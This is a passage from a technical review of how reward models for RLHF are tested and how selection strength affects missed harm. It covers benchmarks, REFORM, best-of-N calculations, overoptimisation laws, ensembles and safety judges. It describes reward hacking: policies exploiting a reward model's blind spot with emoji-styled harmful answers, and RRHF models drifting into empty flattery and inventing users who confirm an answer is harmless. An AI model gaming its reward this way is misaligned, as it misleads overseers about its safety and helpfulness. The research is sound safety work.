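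Zang and colleagues also tested whether unstable reward models lead to worse policies. They used each of five stable and five unstable reward models to train two policies with PPO, one under normal conditions and one with altered prompts and responses. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The less stable the reward model, the worse the second policy did than the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation is probably weaker among reward models in general, because the team chose these ten for being stable or unstable. They trained the policies on the same chat data they had used for the audit, and did not test whether the policies became more harmful.

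### Disagreements with human labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a small open reward model, with 435 million parameters, before and after it trained on HH-RLHF. The model agreed with the human label on 57% of the dataset's 160,800 pairs before this training and 74% after. It therefore still ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label, even though it had trained on this dataset.

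Training corrected the reward model's ranking of 26% of all pairs but reversed another 8% that the earlier version had ranked correctly. A developer who compared the two versions by accuracy alone would see only the net gain. The pairs that changed from right to wrong are easy to list, and a person should read the ones about safety before the new version replaces the old one.

Many of the disagreements may come from wrong labels. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of every response. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both versions matched that label, but on only 34% of those where neither did and 47% of those that training reversed. The two models learned separately, so a label that both disagree with is often suspect. This is consistent with the earlier finding that Cleanlab flagged 39% of the samples in this dataset. However,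 two models can lack the same knowledge, so discarding every label they both disagree with could, as with SelectiveRM, remove the labels of the few labellers who noticed a hazard.

The team also estimated how much each feature of a response affects its reward. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and a positive tone, and the team used a regression to separate their effects while allowing for differences between prompts. Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than an otherwise similar harmful one, but after training it scored 2.09 points higher. Eloquence still added 0.81 points after training, and rewriting responses in a more positive tone made wrong rankings more likely. This is an easy way to check whether style could outweigh safety, but it covers only the harms that the labelling model detects.

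### Testing particular subjects and languages

Safety scores vary widely by subject. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the leading reward models did well on non-violent crime and specialised advice, but all were weak on privacy and intellectual property. On sexual content, some were right more than 70% of the time and others did worse than chance. A developer therefore needs test pairs for the subjects and languages that the finished model will handle.

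The two responses in a pair should differ as little as possible apart from the hazard. To test for the laundry problem, a developer could take a good answer about bleach and vinegar and delete only the warning. If the safe answer were also longer and friendlier, the reward model might score it higher for those reasons. The developer can then translate the pair into each language the model will support and check that the safe answer still scores higher.

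The pairs of responses used to test a reward model should vary by subject. Zhou and colleagues note that a request about violent crime calls for a firm refusal, whereas someone who mentions self-harm also needs care. A mental-health test should therefore pair cold refusals with supportive replies. A medical test could pair two answers that contain no errors, one of which omits a dangerous drug interaction.

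*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) explains that *RewardBench* pairs correct programs with buggy ones. A test for insecure code needs pairs in which both programs work but differ in security, because a login page can work correctly for its users and still let an attacker read the database. For a model that uses tools, each response in a pair should include the model's actions as well as its final message. Otherwise the reward model scores the message without information about what the model did, like the labeller who couldn't see the failed installation.

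A reward model can pass a small test and still have a high error rate. If it ranks 20 out of 20 pairs correctly, its true error rate on such pairs could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to rank about 300 pairs without an error. RMB has 1,021 harmlessness prompts, or only about 85 per kind of risk, and a developer who also wants results by language would have to divide them further.

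### Using the reward model to find its own failures

All of these tests require someone to think of the hazard first. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) instead use the reward model itself to search for responses it scores wrongly. Their method, REFORM, then adds those responses to the training data.

To find bad responses with high scores, they first train a policy on the preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write the kind of response people rejected. As it writes, REFORM considers the k most likely next tokens and chooses the one that maximises

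$$r(x,\,y_{\le i})+\alpha\log\pi^{-}(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

where y_≤i is the text so far including the new token, π⁻ is the policy with reversed preferences, and α sets how much fluency counts. Suppose one token would bring the reward to 1.2 and has a probability of 10%, and another would bring it to 0.9 with a probability of 60%. With α at 0.5, the totals are 0.05 and 0.64, so REFORM chooses the second. Without the fluency term, the search could end in high-scoring nonsense.

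To find good responses that score low, it does the opposite, generating text with a normally trained policy and choosing tokens that lower the reward. One example is a warning about bombs with "dangerous" and "bomb" in capitals. The warning is still good, but the capitals lower its reward.

REFORM runs this search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, because earlier work suggested that such pairs have the most influence on training. It keeps a new bad response only if the reward model scores it above the original good one, and a new good response only if the model scores it below the original bad one. REFORM then adds the corrected pairs to the original data and trains a new reward model on the combined set. For HH-RLHF, this increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

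The robustness tests altered responses with padding, capital letters, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. In the workshop version of the paper, Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement of 35 to 45%. They measured how far accuracy fell after each change, so an improvement of 40% would presumably turn a fall of 10 percentage points into one of 6. The new reward model did slightly worse with capital letters. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so those differences amount to about three and nine pairs and could easily be due to chance.

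REFORM also found weaknesses that had not been specified in advance. With a Qwen reward model, it produced examples that exploited switching between languages, which didn't happen with a Mistral one. But its clearest advantage over simpler methods was in finding good responses with low scores. Random changes and prompts about known features also worked for finding bad responses with high scores, which include missed harms. REFORM may therefore do more to prevent over-refusal than to find missed harms.

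The method would probably miss a hazard absent from the data. The search starts from the comparisons that the reward model handles most confidently, and the policy trained on reversed labels learns what counts as bad from those same labels. If the labellers never considered chlorine gas, reversing their choices would not teach that policy to recommend mixing bleach and vinegar. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the method can't generate every possible failure and doesn't explain the ones it finds. They also used the automatically generated pairs without a new round of human labelling, which they recommend as an improvement.

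### Asking people about conflicts with the policy

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for likely mistakes in cases where the reward model and the policy disagree. When the reward model gives a high score to a response the policy rarely writes, either the policy could usefully learn from that score or the score is wrong. The team sends these cases to people instead of trying to settle them automatically.

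They sample several responses to each prompt and compare each one's reward with its log probability under the policy. The two numbers are on different scales, so they first subtract the average for that prompt and divide by the standard deviation:

$$\text{conflict}(x,y)=\left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

If a response has a reward two standard deviations above average and a log probability half a standard deviation below, its conflict score is 2.5. A second measure compares how the policy and the reward model rank all the responses to a prompt. For example, eight responses make 28 pairs. If the two rankings put 10 pairs in the same order and 18 in opposite orders, the result is (10 − 18)/28, or −0.29, on a scale from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The method selects prompts with low agreement between the rankings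 and a high average conflict score.

In the safety experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a policy and a reward model on largely different categories of harm, leaving some categories, including environmental damage, that neither had seen. The reward model missed the harm in advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, scoring it 3.91. It scored a reply that discouraged violence 3.48. Both responses had a high reward and a relatively low probability, so the conflict score could not separate the mistake from the good correction.

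The team compared their selection with the same number of randomly chosen responses. They used eight samples per prompt and three thresholds for the conflict score. After retraining the reward model on the new labels, they trained the policy with PPO and measured its average cost, where lower is safer:

| Conflict threshold | Random selection | Selection by conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 |
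| 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 |

PPO with the original reward model had a cost of 3.92. Selecting by conflict was better at every threshold, and results with GPT-4o as the labeller were similar. The random column casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' further conclusion that a higher threshold improves safety while using fewer labels. Those responses were selected without regard to conflict, yet the result also improved sharply at 1.6, when there were fewer of them. Something else, such as variation between training runs, may explain part of the change.

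In the results above, a cost model trained on the full safety dataset supplied the labels rather than people, and a model of the same kind appears to have measured the outcome. Labels from a person with three minutes and no knowledge of chemistry would be much less reliable.

Liu and colleagues start with a strong policy and argue that its likely responses are usually trustworthy when the reward model also approves of them. The laundry answer is a counterexample. If the policy readily suggests bleach after vinegar and the reward model scores that answer highly, the two models agree, so the method would not flag the answer for a chemist to check. Some of the labelling budget should therefore go to cases where the two models agree, especially in subjects where a mistake would be serious.

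### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Accuracy predicts best-of-N results fairly well. Zhou and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of five responses and measured the results with other benchmarks, including one for harmful requests. Scores on their lists generally predicted these results better than scores on their pairs did. *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores also predict best-of-N performance well but are less reliable for PPO, where the rest of the training set-up also matters. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top reward models of 2024, higher *RewardBench* scores went with worse results after RLHF.

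Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain one reason for this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. As the earlier examples of PPO and GRPO showed, reinforcement learning depends on whether a response scores above or below the policy's average. Suppose the average reward on a prompt is 1.0, a good response scores 0.2 and a worse one scores 0.4. An accuracy test counts this ranking as an error. But both responses score below average, so training generally discourages both, and their order makes little difference to the policy.

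Some reward errors can speed up training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a fairly good one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. When the policy started out much more likely to give the fairly good response, it settled on that response and took a long time to find the best one. Wrongly scoring the fairly good response at −1 kept the policy from settling on it, so it found the best one sooner. With a safety reward, though, the fairly good response might be a vague but harmless answer. If the reward model also overrated a detailed, dangerous answer, underrating the vague one would push the policy towards the dangerous one.

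The team used this analysis to define harm-aware accuracy. Let y⁺ be the preferred response, y₁⁻ to y_K⁻ the others, and V̄(x) the policy's average reward on the prompt. The reward model passes an example if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-)<\max\{\,r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\,\}$$

To pass, the reward model must rank the preferred response first or score all the others below the policy's average. The "harm" in the measure's name is harm to optimisation, so the measure can miss harm to people. In the example above, the reward model would still pass if the average of 1.0 came from dangerous answers that the policy often gives and the reward model overrates.

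Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, repeating every run three times, and used another reward model to represent the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted how much the language models improved better than ordinary accuracy, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. A developer who picked the most accurate reward model could easily end up with a worse policy. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a general dataset that Zhou and colleagues list as having no harmlessness test, so the experiment doesn't show how well safety accuracy predicts a safe policy.

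The same analysis shows why testing the reward model can't replace testing the policy. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that a wrong score on a very unlikely response has almost no effect on training. They call such errors benign. But a correct score would have almost no effect either, so training would leave the response about as likely as before. A busy service could therefore give a rare dangerous answer many times a day, even if the reward model scores that answer correctly.

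## Choosing how strongly to select for high reward

Every method in the first section selects for high reward, and the developer decides how strongly. Best-of-64 selects more strongly than best-of-4, and a long reinforcement learning run with a weak KL penalty can select even more strongly than either. Stronger selection removes harmful responses that the reward model catches, as long as there is a safe response to choose instead. Its effect on harmful responses that the reward model misses depends on how they score.

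### One miss rate, three outcomes

Suppose 5% of a policy's responses are harmful and the reward model fails to detect a fifth of them. Suppose also that samples are independent and that every detected harmful response scores below every safe response. On average, 100 samples then contain 95 safe responses, four harmful responses that the reward model detects and one that it misses.

If missed harms score like safe responses, two samples give almost the full benefit of selection. Best-of-2 picks a caught harm only when both samples are caught harms, which happens 0.16% of the time. Otherwise the winner is in effect a random draw from the safe responses and missed harms, so it is harmful about one time in 96. Selection therefore cuts harm from 5% to about 1%, and more samples barely lower it further.

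As in the first section's example of overrated responses, missed harms that score above every safe response win whenever the N samples include one. The chance of that is

$$1-0.99^{N}$$

which is 15% for 16 samples and 47% for 64. A reward model can also fall between these extremes. In the middle column below, a fifth of the missed harms (0.2% of all samples) outscore everything else, and the rest score like safe responses. The figures are the chance that the winner is harmful.

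| Samples per prompt | Missed harms score like safe responses | A fifth of missed harms score highest | All missed harms score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 1.0% | 12.8% | 47.4% |
| 256 | 1.0% | 40.6% | 92.4% |

When all missed harms score highest, best-of-N does more harm than taking a single sample once N reaches 6. In the middle column, this happens once N reaches 22. The reward model misses a fifth of the harm in every column, so a developer can't tell which column applies from the miss rate alone and has to look at the highest-scoring responses.

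Training on the winners compounds the effect. Suppose a developer uses reward-ranked fine-tuning with 16 samples per prompt, and the policy learns to reproduce the winners exactly. If all missed harms score highest, they make up 15% of the samples in the second round and 92% of that round's winners. Two rounds are equivalent to selecting the best of 256 samples from the original policy, because 16 × 16 = 256. If missed harms score like safe responses, they still make up about 1% of the second round's winners.

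These figures assume that every prompt has the same 1% chance of producing a missed harm. If all missed harms instead come from 2% of prompts, and make up half the responses to those prompts, best-of-64 can raise the overall rate only to about 2%. But users who send those prompts would almost always get a harmful answer.

### Why complying can earn extra reward

The left-hand column probably fits the laundry question best. A good answer and a dangerous one may differ by a single sentence of warning, and a reward model that hasn't learned that mixing vinegar with bleach is dangerous is likely to score them about the same. Selecting for high reward would then leave the hazard about as common as before. The reward model might, however, score the answer with the warning higher because it is more detailed.

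Requests for something dangerous are different, because the safe response is often a refusal or a general explanation. If the reward model detects the danger, it scores the refusal highest. If the wording hides the danger, as in the pyrotechnics question that OpenAI's o3 answered, the reward model scores the responses as if the request were ordinary. Refusing an ordinary request is very unhelpful, so the failure to detect the danger also makes compliance score much higher than refusal.

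When the reward model fails to penalise several harmful candidates, selection favours the most complete and usable one, so the harm can become more severe even if it doesn't become more frequent. Labelling instructions that put helpfulness first, like InstructGPT's, can encourage this.

A service that receives both kinds of request will probably get results similar to the middle column, with most of the harmful winners coming from disguised requests. The share could be very different from a fifth, and a developer can estimate it by having people check the winners at several values of N.

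### How far best-of-N moves a policy

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by KL divergence. For best-of-N, the divergence from the starting model is at most

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives 0.64 for 4 samples, 1.84 for 16, 3.17 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000. Many papers use it as an exact value. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) explains that later proofs establish it as an upper bound, which is tight under some assumptions.

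Harm can change a lot even when the divergence is small. Raising missed harm from 1% to 47% of responses, while leaving everything else in proportion, takes a divergence of only 1.5, less than half of what best-of-64 allows.

Best-of-N has another limit that is more useful for safety. It only picks from its N samples, so no response can become more than N times as likely as it was before selection. If one response in a million is harmful, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 16 in a million, however much the reward model overrates it. Reinforcement learning has no such cap. With β at 0.1, an extra reward of 1.5 makes a response millions of times as likely relative to its rivals, as shown in the first section.

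### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human labels would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a policy against the smaller models with best-of-N or PPO.

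The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constant a reflects the early gain, and b reflects how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, the best-of-N curve peaks at a gold score of 1.0 with about 150 samples and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

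Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar effect, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

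Gao and colleagues separate two reasons why a response can be worse than its reward suggests. The first is noise. If the reward is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both follow a normal distribution, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better in true quality. Stronger selection still improves quality in this case, so this noise can't explain why quality would fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the second reason, which is that selection reaches responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after it has stopped being useful.

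Since the gold model defined quality, the experiment could not show harm that didn't lower the gold model's score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the preferences recorded in labels and what people really want.

Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods such as DPO, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic. Correcting for a preference for long answers didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

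Gao and colleagues could not find a neat formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one for a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

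$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy that moves further than the logarithm of the relevant comparisons gains nothing by it and risks over-optimisation. More data allow more selection, but only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by roughly 40%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the peak gold reward with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The square root of log M fitted the results much better than M or the square root of M did. For the smallest reward model, it fitted only slightly better than log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), so the square root in the formula is less certain than the logarithm.

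The term pM suggests that a KL limit based on the whole dataset would be far too loose for rare hazards. If only ten of 100,000 comparisons concern a hazard, the logarithm is 2.3 for that hazard, compared with 11.5 for the whole dataset. The theory does not prove that this problem occurs, because it assumes the same p for every prompt.

### Low average error and high regret

A reward model can be accurate on nearly all of its training distribution and still lead to a bad policy. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in an online summary of their ICML paper. Regret measures how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy, scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

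Their example is a chatbot whose reward model correctly penalises harmful answers except in one odd style, where a cat emoji replaces every space. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting model refuses a harmful request 60% of the time, gives an ordinary harmful answer 39.9% of the time and gives a harmful answer in the emoji style 0.1% of the time. The true reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for either harmful answer. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the emoji answer a 2. Its average error over the starting model's responses is 0.1% of 2, or 0.002. But the policy that maximises the reward model's score always gives the harmful answer in the emoji style, so its regret is 1.

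A KL penalty changes the result, because moving all the probability to a rare answer is costly. With the formula for the ideal policy from the first section, the outcomes are:

| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | Ordinary harmful answer | Harmful answer in emoji style | All harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 19.8% | 20.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 1.1% | 9.3% |
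| 1 | 19.6% | 0.4% | 19.9% |
| Before training | 39.9% | 0.1% | 40.0% |

A weak penalty for departing from the original model lets the policy exploit the reward model's error, while a strong one preserves ordinary harmful behavior that training with the reward model would have removed. The best setting here is in between, but the developer could find it only by detecting both kinds of harm.

Fluri and colleagues prove that any fixed penalty can fail. If the starting model gives a bad answer rarely enough, some reward model with a low average error still leads to a policy with high regret. Making the answer ten times rarer cuts its contribution to the average error to a tenth, but adds only β × log 10, or about 2.3β, to the penalty for always giving it. Raising its wrong score slightly makes up for that. In the example, raising the emoji answer's score from 2 to 8 outweighs the penalty when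 β is 0.5, and the average error is still only 0.008.

They also prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret if the training distribution gives every possible response some probability. But the error has to shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest response, and a language model can write so many responses that this is unachievable in practice. For a fixed error limit, sometimes no dataset is good enough. With a limit of 1%, this happens if there are 100 bad policies whose responses don't overlap, such as 100 harmful answer styles, because every dataset gives at least one of them 1% of its weight or less.

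These worst-case results show that a bad reward model could pass the accuracy test. They don't show that ordinary training is likely to produce one, and Fluri and colleagues call their findings weak evidence about current methods. The theorems also concern a policy that has fully optimised its reward, whereas the analysis by Shang and colleagues implies that a real training run may never reinforce an answer with a probability of one in a billion. That protection is weaker when users can ask for the unusual style, because a request to answer in cat emojis, or in a language with little safety data, makes the rare response likely.

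### When RRHF learned to say thank you

The empty pleasantries mentioned in the first section came from an online version of RRHF. Yuan and colleagues normally sampled the training responses before training began, but in this version they sampled them from the policy during training and updated the sampling model every 32 steps.

| Version of RRHF | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Samples drawn before training | −1.03 | 14.75 |
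| Online samples | 0.34 | 63.78 |
| Online samples with a KL penalty | −0.86 | 19.76 |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is to another language model, here a version of GPT-2, and a sharp rise often means the text has become strange. The online replies had turned into strings of thanks, compliments and offers of more help. Their average reward was also far above the −1.24 for the answers people had preferred in the dataset, which should itself have been a warning.

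After answering, the online models also often wrote an imaginary follow-up in which the assistant asked whether its response was harmless and helpful and the user agreed that it was. Yuan and colleagues cut this text off before scoring. If a reward model gives credit for such a claim, safety scores can rise even though the answer itself has not improved.

With a coefficient of 0.01, the KL penalty kept most of the text sensible and still gave a higher reward than PPO's −1.03. Slower selection was also stable when Yuan and colleagues sampled responses in advance, trained the model, and repeated this for three rounds. The reward rose from −1.02 to −0.94, and perplexity stayed below 15.

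Harmful responses were not counted separately in any of these runs. Empty pleasantries are usually harmless, so the online policy may have been safer than the original because its responses were useless.

### Selecting less

The simplest remedy is a smaller N. If all missed harms score highest, the selection model at the start of this section gives the least harm at N = 2, where about 2.2% of winners are harmful. A smaller N reduces quality moderately. If quality is normally distributed and the reward model is perfect, the best of 4 responses is about 1.0 standard deviation above average and the best of 64 is about 2.3, so four samples give over 40% of the gain with a sixteenth of the sampling.

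Theory supports choosing N carefully. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its response beats one from a reference model. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate if the reward model usually ranks typical pairs correctly. Earlier work, which judged policies by expected true reward, had found best-of-N inferior to a more complicated method. Sriraman and Block also give a variant whose guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

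However, win rate is a poor measure of rare, severe harm. A policy that wins 95 out of 100 comparisons but gives lethal advice in the other five still has a high win rate. Sriraman and Block themselves show that accurate pairwise rankings don't guarantee a high expected reward.

A developer can also keep a large N but favour high rewards less strongly. Soft best-of-N picks response i with probability proportional to e^(r_i/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. Aminian and colleagues rescale rewards to spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the starting model's responses. On that scale, with τ at 0.5, all missed harms at the top and a large N, about 3.6% of chosen responses are harmful, compared with 47% for ordinary best-of-64. More than a third of that 3.6% is caught harm, which soft selection still occasionally picks. Aminian and colleagues report that soft selection reduces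 over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty and early stopping have much the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the smaller model's score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so using it was like stopping sooner. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. The RRHF run is consistent with it, since the penalty kept the policy from going too far, but that comparison doesn't show that the penalty produced a better policy than early stopping would have.

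Early stopping needs a measurement other than the reward. *Lecture 9* of the course based on Lambert's textbook, RLHF Book, describes runs that seem to be going well because the training reward keeps rising, while results on other evaluations peak and then decline. To limit harm, the developer would have to stop when harmful responses start to increase, which works only if the safety judge detects harms the reward model misses.

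Another option is to collect new labels during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the constants stay the same and that the distances add up across stages. New labels should help when the policy produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on and a person can see what is wrong with them.

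The experiments on weaker selection all measured quality or a general reward, so they show that moderate selection can prevent a decline in quality. The argument that it also helps against harm the reward model misses is still based only on calculation.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. If five models each miss a fifth of harmful responses and their errors are independent, all five miss only about one harmful response in 3,000 (0.2⁵). Ranking responses by the lowest of their five scores would then nearly eliminate missed harm.

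Averaging the scores is riskier. Suppose four models give a dangerous answer a 3 and the fifth, which detects the hazard, gives it a −2. The average is 2, so the dangerous answer beats a safe one that averages 1.5. Using the lowest score would put the dangerous answer last, but it would also let any single model penalise a safe response. If each model wrongly penalises a different 1% of safe responses, the ensemble penalises nearly 5%, and the policy may learn to refuse too often.

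Neither rule works when all the members make the same mistake. Models trained on the same comparisons will share the labellers' blind spots, and models built from the same language model may share gaps in knowledge. If none of the five reward models has learned to link vinegar with bleach, all five will score the laundry answer as safe, and their agreement could make the developer more confident in it. Suppose all five models miss half of the harmful responses that were missed in the original example, or 0.5% of samples, and score them above every safe response. With 64 samples, a harmful response would still rank first 27% of the time.

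Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues state in the title of one of these studies that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". These studies concern over-optimisation in general, so they can't establish how much missed harm an ensemble would remove. A developer could make errors more independent by training the ensemble's members on labels from different groups of people, including specialists, and by starting from different language models.

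### Lowering the score of unfamiliar responses

Pessimistic selection subtracts something from the reward when the reward model may be out of its depth. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by training a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal activity. It trains on the policy's ordinary responses, so it predicts well on familiar text and badly on unusual text. The size of its error, α, becomes the penalty:

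$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

When λ is 1, a response with a reward of 2.0 and an error of 2.5 scores −0.5. A more familiar response with a reward of 1.2 and an error of 0.3 scores 0.9, so it ranks higher.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on problems with known correct answers. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy with 512 samples.

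| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two tests, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it and choosing the most familiar response worked best. In one example, the reward model ranked a long but wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved that solution down to 996th. This was partly because the solution didn't follow the required answer format, so some of the gain may come from detecting bad formatting.

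Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but they did not test it on harmful responses. The method should work well against the emoji answer, which is rare and unlike the policy's normal text. The laundry answer would be harder to catch because the policy writes similar answers all the time, so the second network would not register it as unusual.

The penalty could even favour harmful responses. If a policy normally complies with a certain kind of dangerous request, its occasional refusals are unfamiliar, so the method would lower their scores. A developer could reduce this risk by adding good refusals and careful answers to the second network's training data, and should then check harmful and harmless prompts separately at each value of N.

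## Tracking missed harm during training

Testing a reward model before training shows how it scores a fixed set of responses. Training then changes the responses the policy produces, so a kind of harm that the reward model misses in one response out of a hundred at the start may become much rarer or much more common by the end. A developer therefore has to keep measuring missed harm throughout training.

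Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, using a safety judge as the reward. Their main judge, Jev, is a commercial model from TypeSafe. It reads a prompt, a response and a fixed question, and returns the probability that the answer is yes, without writing any text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report that Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and that ordinary language models cost 16 to 325 times as much for the same judging. Lee and colleagues paid about $2 in judging fees for a full training run.

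The probability p that a response is harmful also gives the judge's confidence, which is the larger of p and 1 − p. Lee and colleagues set a confidence threshold of 0.93. A response with p = 0.30 has a confidence of only 0.70, so a developer can send it to a stronger and more expensive judge. A response with p = 0.04 has a confidence of 0.96 and passes without a second check. If that response is harmful, it is a confident miss, and a stronger judge used only for uncertain cases would not catch it.

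### Checking the judge before and after an update

Lee and colleagues propose a four-stage protocol. First, before training, the developer settles the wording of the question and picks the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the judge's confident verdicts are correct on 100 labelled examples. Second, the developer runs the judge on a larger set of human-labelled responses to see which way it tends to err. Third, the developer trains a policy on the judge's scores and tracks missed harm. Fourth, people read some of the responses the judge passed. When the judge's supplier releases an update, the developer repeats the second and third stages and checks that the old threshold still meets the 95% rule. A replacement judge has to go through all four stages.

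In the second stage, 267 of the 1,609 responses in WildGuardTest, a public test, were harmful, and Jev confidently passed 30 of them, or 11.2%. It never confidently flagged a harmless response. The 95% rule allows this because it counts all confident verdicts together. Jev was confident about roughly 1,300 responses, most of them harmless, so it was still correct on nearly 98% of them despite the 30 errors. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but 63% of all responses would then need a second judge.

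A new version of Jev confidently missed 29 harmful responses, compared with 30 for the old version, and the two versions agreed on at least 98% of items in every dataset. Rescoring all 4,324 test items cost 14 cents, so developers have little reason to skip this check after an update.

Lee and colleagues also added sentences to harmful responses, including claims that the response was safe. These additions reversed at most 1.7% of Jev's verdicts that a response was harmful, and none of the confident ones. This is encouraging because the online RRHF models invented users who confirmed that an answer was harmless. Jev's question includes an instruction to ignore such claims.

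### The share and the amount of passed harm

For the third stage, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. About 40% of the prompts were harmful requests. A response to one of these earned a reward of 1 − p, where p was Jev's estimate of the probability that the response was harmful. An estimate of 4%, for example, gave a reward of 0.96. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, evaluated the responses only for measurement. Lee and colleagues counted a response as harmful if Qwen3Guard, their main reference, labelled it unsafe.

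Let N be the number of responses to harmful prompts, H the number that the reference judge calls harmful, and M the number of those that the training judge confidently passes. The two measures are

$$\text{share}=\frac{M}{H}\qquad\qquad \text{amount}=\frac{M}{N}=\text{share}\times\frac{H}{N}$$

In Lee and colleagues' terms, the gate-pass rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge confidently passes, and the passed-harm rate is the share of all responses that are harmful and confidently passed. Suppose that 1,000 responses to harmful prompts include 100 harmful ones, and the judge confidently passes 10 of these. If training reduces the harmful responses to 30 in 1,000 and the judge passes 6, the gate-pass rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but the passed-harm rate falls from 1% to 0.6%. Both kinds of harm have become rarer, but the harm that the judge detects has fallen faster than the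 harm it passes, which Lee and colleagues call concentration.

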